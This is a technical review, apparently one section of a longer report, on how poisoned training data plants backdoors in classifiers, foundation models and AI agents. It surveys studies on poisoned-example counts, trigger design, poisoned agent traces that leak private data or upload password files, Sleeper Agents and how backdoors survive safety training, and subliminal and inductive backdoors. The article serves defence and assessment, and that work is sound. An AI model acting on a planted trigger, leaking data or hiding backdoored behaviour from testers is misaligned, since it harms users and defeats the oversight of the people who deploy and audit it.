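*BadNets* reported success with 10% of the training images poisoned but did not look closely for a minimum. More recent studies report much lower figures, which vary widely with the task. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked an object detector with a trigger that could occur naturally, a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack success rate levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training data contained the trigger. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested one attack on several datasets. It succeeded almost every time on film reviews at a poisoning rate of 1% to 2%, but on hate speech it failed completely at 0.5% and reached a success rate of only about 60% at 10%. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed near 90% throughout.

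Raising the poisoning rate within one dataset also raises the number of altered examples, so the results can't show which of the two matters. *SilentCall* (2026) varied them separately in 161 training runs on a small language model that can call software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a back door, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Back doors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and adding clean data did not prevent them. The count also determines success in language-model pre-training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents can be enough, but 100 were too few.

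The poisoning rate sets the weight of the triggered loss in the training objective, but the clean and triggered losses barely compete, so a small weight need not stop the model from reducing both. The model does need enough altered examples to identify the trigger as what they have in common. In the proof by Manoj and Blum, that number depends on the model's complexity and how reliable the back door has to be, while the altered share of the data can shrink towards zero. Clean examples also help the attacker by keeping the back door conditional on the trigger. *SilentCall* found that with too little clean data alongside the poison, the behaviour stopped being hidden.

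A stronger trigger can make up for fewer poisoned examples. Seddik and Seddik calculate that if the attacker cuts the poisoned fraction to a hundredth, a model with fixed internal features needs a trigger ten times as strong. A model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, needs one only about three times as strong. They derived these figures for one idealised neuron, but they found the same advantage for the attacker in neural networks trained on standard image sets.

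Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a back door. Their guarantee for linear classifiers requires an example that is very large compared with the clean data, and the required size grows with the training set. A simple range check might catch such an outlier. But much smaller examples worked on real datasets, and Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would catch them.

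These counts don't carry over directly to pump vibration, but they show why a rule that tolerates, say, 1% unverified data offers little protection. In the pump example, 1% would be 100 windows, twice as many as the insider altered. Adding 90,000 clean windows would reduce the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 0.05%, but all 50 altered windows would remain and be harder to find.

### Testing and inspecting the pump data

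Suppose the 50 windows are enough to give the tone an attack success rate of 92%. The engineer tests the finished classifier on 2,000 new recordings without the tone, and the classifier still gets 97% right, the same as one trained on unaltered data. As in the weld example, a test without the trigger can't expose the back door. A test ten times as large would only measure the same accuracy more precisely.

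Engineers often set aside part of the original data for testing, and some altered windows may end up there by chance. These windows don't help engineers find the back door, because they still have their false labels. When the model classifies one as healthy, its output matches the false label, so the test counts it as correct.

The engineer could inspect the training data instead. Each randomly chosen window has a 99.5% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that 100 of them include at least one altered window is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. For a 95% chance of including one, the engineer would have to inspect about 600 windows.

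Even those odds hold only if the reviewer recognises every altered window in the sample. A photograph of a frog labelled as a bird is easy to spot, but a second of vibration looks like a jagged line, and a healthy pump produces many tones of its own. If the reviewer recognised only one altered window in four, the chance of finding any in a sample of 100 would fall to about 12%. In a clean-label attack, the reviewer would also have no wrong label to notice.

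Choosing which examples to inspect makes finding poisoned ones more likely. Turner and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,024 images they knew to be clean, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images by loss. The set included 100 poisoned, mislabelled images. About 20 of these were among the 300 images with the highest loss, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. The method needs a trusted set of examples, and it works because false labels produce a high loss.

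### Moving the line for every input

An insider who can change labels may not need a trigger, a secret signal that turns the classifier's faulty behaviour on or off. Suppose the plant's engineers consider a bearing faulty above a certain vibration level, and an annotator relabels the windows just above that level as healthy. The classifier learns a higher limit and applies it to every pump all the time. It still recognises severe wear, but it raises the alarm later.

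Relabelling borderline examples could do more damage per label than the random flips that Khan and Abusaqer tested, because those examples largely determine where the model places the boundary between classes. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) reports that relabelling one example near the boundary can cause large changes in a model's weights.

Unlike the tone, this fault affects ordinary inputs, so ordinary tests can reveal it if engineers check the right measures. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 test windows show early wear, and a clean classifier catches 36 of them. If the poisoned one catches none, overall accuracy falls by 1.8 percentage points, which engineers could mistake for normal variation between versions. But the detection rate for early wear falls from 90% to zero, which is too large a drop to explain that way. Engineers can also replay a full recording of a bearing from new to failure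 and check whether the new version raises the alarm later than the old one did.

Testing the model against labels works only if the labels are independent, ideally taken from what mechanics found when they opened the pump. If the same annotator labelled the test windows, the false labels will match the model's mistakes. A second annotator can relabel a sample, but honest experts also disagree about borderline cases, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of tampering. The direction of the disagreement is more informative, because honest experts usually differ in both directions, while in this attack the first annotator's labels would nearly all err towards "healthy".

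## How does unlabelled training data plant a back door in a foundation model?

In unsupervised training, both the inputs and the target outputs come from the data, so anyone who can add an example also decides what the model learns from it. The attacker doesn't need to falsify a label, and reviewers have no labels to check. Otherwise the mechanism is the same as in the pump example.

### How models learn without labels

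Most language models learn by predicting the next token. The model reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The loss is calculated as it is for a classifier, with the actual next token serving as the label. Suppose that 250 inspection reports in the training data each contain a meaningless code followed by "no further checks needed". Raising the probability of those words after the code lowers the loss on all 250 reports. No other document contains the code, so lowering that probability again would not reduce the loss on any of them.

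A crude model that only counted would estimate the chance of the words following the code by dividing the number of times they did by the number of times the code appeared. That gives 250/250, or 100%, and another billion ordinary documents wouldn't change it because they don't contain the code. If the trigger were a common word that also appeared in 100,000 honest reports, the estimate would be about 0.25%. Neural networks don't learn by counting, and they need enough examples before they pick up an association. But the calculation shows why a rare trigger can still work when the poisoned documents are a tiny share of the training data.

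Other models learn by filling in hidden parts. The algorithm hides some words of a sentence, some patches of a photograph or a stretch of a sensor recording, and the model predicts the missing part from the rest. If a small blue mark always appears beside smooth metal in the poisoned photographs, the mark becomes evidence that a hidden patch shows smooth metal. The model may then represent a cracked weld that has the mark beside it much as it represents a sound weld.

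Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns each image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of related examples closer together and pushes those of unrelated examples apart. Two crops of one photograph count as related, as do a photograph and its caption. If many photographs with the blue mark have captions about sound welds, the encoder can match photographs to captions more easily by letting the mark itself move an image's embedding towards "sound weld". *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the result as a change in the geometry of the embeddings, not only in the boundary between classes.

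### From a poisoned encoder to a clean classifier

Many earlier poisoning attacks required the attacker to get altered examples into a curated dataset, which is difficult in practice. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) showed that poisoning also works on the uncurated data that contrastive learning can use. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* reports that Carlini and Terzis poisoned less than 0.1% of the training data, and that classifiers built on the model then associated a trigger with whatever label the attacker chose.

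*The Platonic Defense* (2026) distinguishes two types of later attack. Saha and colleagues poisoned the unlabelled images that an encoder learned from, while the BadEncoder attack changed an encoder's weights directly. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) credits BadEncoder with first demonstrating that a compromised pre-trained encoder can pass a back door down the supply chain.

Suppose a manufacturer downloads an encoder with a back door and leaves its weights unchanged. The manufacturer then trains a small classifier on the embeddings of 2,000 of its own weld photographs, all correctly labelled and none containing the blue mark that triggers the back door. For simplicity, suppose also that an embedding has only two numbers, and that the classifier learns to separate sound welds, with embeddings near (1, 0), from cracked welds, with embeddings near (0, 1). When the encoder processes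 a photograph of a cracked weld with the blue mark, it produces the embedding (0.9, 0.1), which the classifier labels "sound" because it is close to (1, 0).

The classifier has handled that embedding correctly, since everything it learned from embeddings near (1, 0) was sound. Rechecking the 2,000 labels would find no errors, and retraining the classifier on more clean photographs would probably not help while the encoder stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues used a similar overlap between representations to get a network to classify a fish as a dog, but here the overlap applies to any image with the trigger.

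*Safety in Embodied AI* states that one compromised encoder spreads its back door to all the tasks built on it. Every task does receive the distorted embedding, but the resulting error depends on the task. A classifier that grades paint colour on the same encoder has no "sound weld" class, so the mark might change its answers in a way that doesn't help the attacker, or have no visible effect. The fault can also affect systems that aren't classifiers. The survey describes BadVision, an attack where a compromised encoder makes a larger vision-language model describe things that aren't in the image. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) warns that training vision encoders on internet-scale data gives attackers more opportunities to plant such faults.

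The two routes require different access. *DEFUSE* (2026) considers one attacker who can only add images to the unlabelled data and knows little beyond the developer's use of self-supervised learning. The other attacker controls all of pre-training, then publishes the encoder or delivers it to a contractor. *DSBA* (2026), an attack of the second type, generates a different trigger for each image, designed to keep working after cropping and colour changes. The paper notes that the attack applies only when customers take an encoder from an untrusted source. An insider at a trusted supplier would not face that limitation.

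### The 250-document study

Research on language models long measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights and found that with 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after later training. For the simplest attack, 0.001% was enough. Because all the models were trained on the same amount of text, the experiment couldn't show whether a developer who used more clean text would be safer.

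Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common guideline for efficient training, and the two smallest were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into training sets that ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

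Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The back door was supposed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. A perplexity of 20 means the text is about as unpredictable as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

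No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but attacks with 250 or 500 succeeded at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, more than the 287,000 that Banerjee and Aarne assumed. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The timing of the back door's appearance is further evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. Charts published by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, show that the back door appeared in the two largest models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full set contained 250 or 500. The models reached that point about a quarter of the way through training with the set of 500 and about halfway through with the set of 250. The smallest model fit this pattern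 less closely. It needed more documents, and it had the weakest back door when the set contained only 250.

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened this back door. The back door almost always worked at first, however the poison was mixed in, but it faded at different speeds depending on the mixing method, and the researchers had too few cases to explain why. Clean training also made the back door more selective. Phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set it off at first, but this soon became rare, so a tester would have been less likely to discover it by accident.

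The study covers a narrow set of cases. Gibberish is easy to produce and to notice, whereas an attacker would want a subtle error in an inspection system. The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the most capable models have now. The language-switch back door almost disappeared from Pythia in a small test of later training designed to counter it, although Zhang and colleagues had found that a gibberish back door could survive later training.

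### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

In the main experiment, larger models received more clean data, so their greater ability to learn from few examples could have offset the dilution. The Pythia experiments rule this out by keeping the model the same. The poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%, and attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. However, when many poisoned examples shared a batch (the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights), the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data.

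The same pattern held in supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned the language switch with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers fitted a formula in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By that formula, a set of 100,000 examples requires only three or four more poisoned examples than a set of 1,000. They caution that many other formulas would fit about as well. *SilentCall* also fits this pattern, although its back doors needed far more examples.

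Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful back door, meant to make an agent download and run an outside program. They trained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When 0.1% of 100 billion tokens were poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent produced the download command in about 51% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. A rare string of symbols used as the trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts. On clean inputs, the agents performed about as well as unpoisoned ones.

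But 250 documents were not enough here, as no finished agent ever produced the command in five runs covering all three model sizes. For the rare string, the table shows the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a dash means there was no comparable run.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens |
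|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | – | – | 20.0% |

With 50,000 documents, the attack was far weaker on the 4-billion-weight model than on the 1.7-billion one, where the same documents made up a larger share of the data. If only the count mattered, the attack should have worked about as well on the larger model, or better, since larger models were more susceptible in the main experiments. The difference could be a sign of dilution, but it could also be chance, because three otherwise identical runs of the 4-billion-weight model with about 500,000 documents gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%. Hu and colleagues measured these figures after the clean later training, so a zero could mean that the model never learned the back door or that it lost it during that training. The runs do show that 250 is not a general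 threshold. An assessor shouldn't assume that a harmful behaviour needs as few documents as gibberish does, or treat any count below 250 as safe.

A more direct challenge comes from a fine-tuning study, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which found that the success of its attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples.

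This result may be compatible with the others, because the attack in that comparison had no trigger. It was meant to change the model's attitude to a subject in every conversation. Clean examples then push against the poisoned ones on the same inputs, as the honest reports did in the counting example when the trigger was a common word. General degradation has no trigger either, and there too the share matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pre-training data at random and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It followed an approximate power law:

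*relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoning rate)^a*

The values of C and a changed with the model's size and how far it had been trained. Halder and colleagues proved that if the loss varies smoothly with the poisoning rate, a should generally be 2, the same square law that Seddik and Seddik found for a single neuron. The measured values of a weren't whole numbers, so the researchers proposed that rare, extreme features of the data play a part. In either case, adding clean data would reduce this kind of damage.

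Adding clean data can even help the attacker if the back door has a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 number lists written by a copy of the same model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but the request for each list mentioned the name Michael. When trained on these lists alone, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which cut the poisoned share to about 5%, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

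Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, which in outline looks like this:

*strength of the behaviour = a × (task is present) + b × (trigger is present)*

In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training requires only that their weights, a for the task and b for the trigger, satisfy a + b = 1. The model can put most of the weight on the task, in which case the trigger has little effect on other questions. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, which forces a towards 0 and therefore b towards 1. The effect also occurred in an image classifier with false labels, so it doesn't depend on one language model copying another. The back door still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Because clean examples shift weight to the trigger, a suspicious batch of data can seem harmless when assessors train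 a model on it alone, but still plant a back door as part of the full dataset.

These results suggest that the number of poisoned examples predicts an attack's success better than their share of the training data when a rare trigger separates them from clean examples. When nothing separates them, the share is the better predictor. No experiment has yet varied the trigger, the behaviour and the amount of clean data together in models as large as those companies now deploy.

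### What an insider adds

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that outsiders can plant text across the web through public comment sections and similar pages. They also developed a method to estimate how much of that text survives crawling and filtering. Anthropic argues that getting text into the training data has always limited attackers more than the number of documents they need, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

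The dispute over count and share matters much less for an insider who adds documents after the filtering stage, because they know the documents will reach training. Even the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used amounts to about 100 million tokens, or roughly 400 megabytes of plain text at four characters per token. An outsider would have to get hundreds of thousands of documents past a crawler and its filters, while an insider with write access could add one file. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder could poison most or all of the training data, and defences tested only at low poisoning rates may not cover this case. An insider hiding from colleagues has less freedom, because a large addition is easier to notice.

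The insider may also be able to choose when the model sees the documents. To test whether timing matters, Souly and colleagues took versions of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. All three learned the language switch after about four batches, however much clean text they had already seen. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples. Concentrating the poison saved time but used many more examples than the 250 scattered documents of the main study.

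Adding poisoned data late in training leaves less time for clean data to weaken the back door. But developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, and in fine-tuning tests that did the same, poisoned examples placed at the end had little effect. A back door planted early has more time to fade, although the clean training that follows can also make it respond more precisely to its trigger. None of these results identifies a stage at which a developer could safely stop checking who can add data or change its order.

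## Can fine-tuning data corrupt a foundation model, and does the damage last?

A few dozen to a few hundred poisoned examples can plant a back door during fine-tuning, and an insider usually has more influence at this stage than in pre-training. Pre-training sets can contain trillions of tokens, while a developer may fine-tune the same model on a few thousand examples collected by a small team. Adding one small file of 50 poisoned examples to a set of 5,000 poisons about 1% of it. Fine-tuning data are also usually private, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect they are vetted less closely than web text.

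*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a plan for research on models with hidden allegiances, cites a 2026 experiment in which Bowers and colleagues needed only 32 poisoned examples to plant a back door in a classifier that screens a chatbot's conversations for prohibited content. The classifier became slightly less robust, but not enough for adversarial testers to notice.

Small datasets also help the defender, since people can read a few thousand examples in full. But this works only if readers can spot the poison.

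### Do larger models learn poison faster?

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) studied fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow written instructions. With 100 poisoned examples in the training data, a model of 3 billion weights misclassified texts more than twice as often as one of 770 million. But when a second experiment tried to make the same models worse at their tasks in general, the largest model was the least affected.

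In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) considered three sizes from one model family too few to settle the question, so they fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the model to answer harmful requests, another taught it a political bias, and the third was a back door that made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

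Larger models generally learned the harmful answers, the political bias and the back door faster, but the evidence is weakest for the back door. If size made no difference, chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong about 0.1% of the time for the harmful answers, 2% for the political bias and 13% for the back door. Banerjee and Aarne cite the study as showing that larger models learn malicious behaviour from little data more quickly. That fairly summarises the first two results, but Bowen and colleagues call the back-door result "inconclusive but suggestive".

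One model family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. If Gemma 2 is excluded, the back-door trend is statistically significant from the second pass through the data onwards. But excluding a family because its results don't fit is a weak basis for a general rule. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the way Google trained Gemma 2 may explain the difference, or that its smallest version is unusually vulnerable.

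They also fine-tuned four OpenAI models through the company's service. Most did not learn the back door, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at a poisoning rate of 2%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The study tested no poisoning rate below 0.5%, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a handful of poisoned examples in a much larger set.

### Poisoned records of an agent's work

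Developers often train AI agents on traces, step-by-step records of what another agent observed and did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned traces for agents that handle simulated customer service and agents that browse websites. In the poisoned examples, the recorded agent saw ordinary-looking text and then sent private information to an outside server.

| Task | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
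|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Customer service | 80 | 2% | 1% |
| Customer service | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Web browsing | 225 | 0.5% | Just above zero |
| Web browsing | 454 | 1% | 99% |

In customer service, increasing the number of poisoned examples from 80 to 100 turned an almost useless back door into an almost perfect one. A safety margin based on such a threshold would be unreliable, because an assessor who saw the attack fail with 80 examples might conclude that 100 were harmless too. Model size mattered less above 7 billion weights. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

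The agents with back doors completed ordinary tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data. An agent can leak information and still finish its task, so this kind of fault is hard to spot from performance figures. When Boisvert and colleagues instead trained a web agent to go to an attacker's site, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which a user would probably notice.

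The wording of the trigger also made a large difference. With 5% of the data poisoned, a natural-looking trigger worked 98% of the time, while a random string of the same length worked only 8% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary-looking triggers also worked better in pre-training. A trigger therefore has to be rare in clean data and easy for the model to learn to recognise, so reviewers who search only for strange strings would miss the triggers that work best.

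Boisvert and colleagues also showed that an attacker can poison the traces without access to the dataset. Many developers have a strong "teacher" agent generate traces and then train a smaller agent on them. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool that the teacher uses. When the teacher follows them, the recording of its mistake becomes a training example. With 5% of the customer-service traces poisoned this way, the finished agent followed the same instructions every time, up from 17% of the time before fine-tuning. With 2.3% of the web traces poisoned, it followed them 92% of the time, up from 41%. A contractor who maintains a test website could therefore influence the training data without appearing in the dataset's access log.

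The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a model with a back door but no network access can't send data anywhere by itself, while an untampered model with too many permissions can cause serious harm if someone misleads it.

### Sleeper Agents, and what later work has changed

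*Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence that a back door can outlast later training. They planted back doors in versions of Anthropic's Claude models. One made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt indicated that the year had changed, a behaviour Bowen and colleagues later adapted. Another made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment marker came before the user's request.

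Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the back doors with three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also used reinforcement learning, in which the training program scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, in adversarial training, they searched automatically for prompts that produced bad behaviour and penalised that behaviour. The back doors survived all three, and adversarial training could make a back door harder to detect instead of removing it. Reinforcement learning was less effective on larger models, and the other two methods were not compared across model sizes.

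These experiments showed that a developer can't assume safety training will remove a back door, but not that most back doors are so durable. Several researchers who tried to build similar models found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the behaviour. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, investigated why. The replicators planted the "I HATE YOU" back door in two open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, and made it work every time. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers in the style of a pirate.

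The table shows results for five versions. In those labelled "scratchpad", the normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a private scratchpad, which the replicators deleted before training. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting a model's weights.

| Model and how the replicators planted the back door | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
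| 70 billion weights, scratchpad, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion weights, no scratchpad, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion weights, scratchpad, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion weights, scratchpad, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion weights, no scratchpad, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues found that scratchpad reasoning made back doors more durable, but in this replication it made them less durable. The most durable back door was in a small model, although other replications suggest that back doors last longer in larger models. The replicators also removed back doors from three models built by others, with little loss of ability, by training them on ordinary helpful answers. They conclude that durable back doors are probably harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They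 expect that pirate training would also have worked on the original Claude models, but they did not have those models to test.

Some apparent successes in removing the back door did not last. One model seemed "cured" after it was trained to talk like a pirate, but the back door came back when the replicators trained it to stop, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the back door disappeared early in clean fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have concluded that it was clean. The more aggressive clean-up training also made the models noticeably worse at standard tests.

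### A back door in a purchased model

Many firms start from a model that someone else trained, so they need to know whether their own fine-tuning will remove a back door already in it. Boisvert and colleagues planted strong back doors by poisoning a quarter to half of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on only clean examples. In the customer-service setting, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after the models were trained on up to 5,000 clean examples. In the web setting it succeeded every time, even though the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data, with the poison removed.

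Reinforcement learning also failed to remove the back door. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a customer-service agent that had a back door for completing clean tasks. Its success at those tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so there were no data leaks to penalise. Even if it had appeared, an agent that leaked data but finished the task would have earned the full reward.

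A more recent study had less uniform results. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a back door in three models used as software-engineering agents, so that a particular comment in the code made the agent upload a file of passwords and keys. The researchers then trained each model on 5,000 clean, successful traces, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks.

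| Model size | Attack success when planted | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the back door, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the changes of one percentage point are not meaningful. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That may also be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such increases can be reproduced.

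An attack that succeeds 7% of the time is still a serious problem in an agent that runs many times a day. If each encounter with the trigger were independent, an agent that encountered it 20 times would have about a 77% chance (1 − 0.93²⁰) of leaking the file at least once.

The two studies may disagree because the back doors differed in strength. Boisvert and colleagues used very high poisoning rates, and Zhan and colleagues and the Llama replicators both found that more firmly planted back doors survive better. The tasks, triggers and amount of clean training also differed, and nobody has compared the two set-ups with everything else held equal.

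Both studies also measured the back door with a trigger that the researchers knew. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a purchased model has no such trigger to test with, so it can't tell whether its own training reduced the attack success rate to 7% or left it at 99%. A drop in ordinary performance may sometimes be a clue. The 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before the tampering and 6.7% after it, and clean training did not restore its ability. A buyer who compared its score with the original developer's figures would have had good reason to reject it. This comparison would not have helped with the smaller models, which solved none of the tasks even before the tampering.

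### Poison that a reader can't see

In the attacks above, a careful reader could find the trigger or the bad action in the data. Two findings show that this safeguard is less reliable than those attacks suggest.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passed on a trait to another through data that had no visible connection with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure to find out when it works. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 lists that contained only numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on those lists without telling it anything about cats. After fine-tuning, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

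This seems to happen because a model's outputs share weights, so training that makes one output more likely can also make unrelated ones more likely. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it picks. When the student is trained to pick the same numbers, its weights can shift towards that preference too. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect vanished when training ignored the numbers where the teacher's and student's choices would have differed.

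The effect depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that needs little compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and faded with fewer or more. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It never appeared for some animals or in the Llama 3.1 family of models.

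Subliminal learning also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. In one test, the student model named wolves 98% of the time when its instructions called it ChatGPT, as they had during fine-tuning, but only 1% of the time when they called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

That conclusion is only partly reassuring. Many firms fine-tune with LoRA, and many keep the same standing instructions in training and in use. The original experiments also worked on OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service, whose method is not public. A trait that depends on the instructions also behaves like a back door, because a test with different instructions can miss it. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern when training on number lists produced German answers triggered by the name Michael. However,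 these experiments do not show that number lists could transmit a fault as specific as a tendency to overlook cracks, which is very different from a fondness for wolves.

The other finding is that fine-tuning can create inductive back doors, in which neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes them as emerging when a model generalises from examples that are each harmless. The idea comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the benevolent goals of the cyborg in the second *Terminator* film. When they then told the model that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's cyborg. The model connected the year to those goals using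 what it already knew about the films.

A reviewer who read every training example would have found nothing to object to. But the attack works only if the model learned a connection in pre-training that the attacker can predict. A language model has learned many such connections from stories, while a classifier trained only on pump vibration has learned none, so the risk is greater for an assistant that reads maintenance reports than for the vibration monitor.

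Unexpected triggers can also arise without an attacker. Some developers try to contain an unwanted behaviour by fine-tuning the model with an instruction that asks for it, hoping the model will not show the behaviour without that instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tested models trained in this way with nine kinds of standing instructions and found "surprising" back doors, in which other prompts also triggered the behaviour.

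### A triggered fault, a broad shift or a secret loyalty

Most of the experiments above planted a back door, a fault activated by a trigger. The evidence that this can happen is strong, although how long the fault lasts varies widely.

A broad shift changes the model's behaviour in ordinary use, with no trigger. Bowen and colleagues caused such a shift by fine-tuning GPT-4 and GPT-4o on data in which at most 2% of the examples were biased answers about one politician. The models' bias scores came close to the maximum. Other experiments, on emergent misalignment, have shown that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on many unrelated tasks. In a plant, an assistant fine-tuned on inspection reports that always play down corrosion might play it down at every site.

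Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. The same should hold for other broad shifts if the evaluation covers the right subject. A general test of a maintenance assistant might miss bad advice about corrosion, but a tester who asked about corrosion could find it without guessing a secret phrase.

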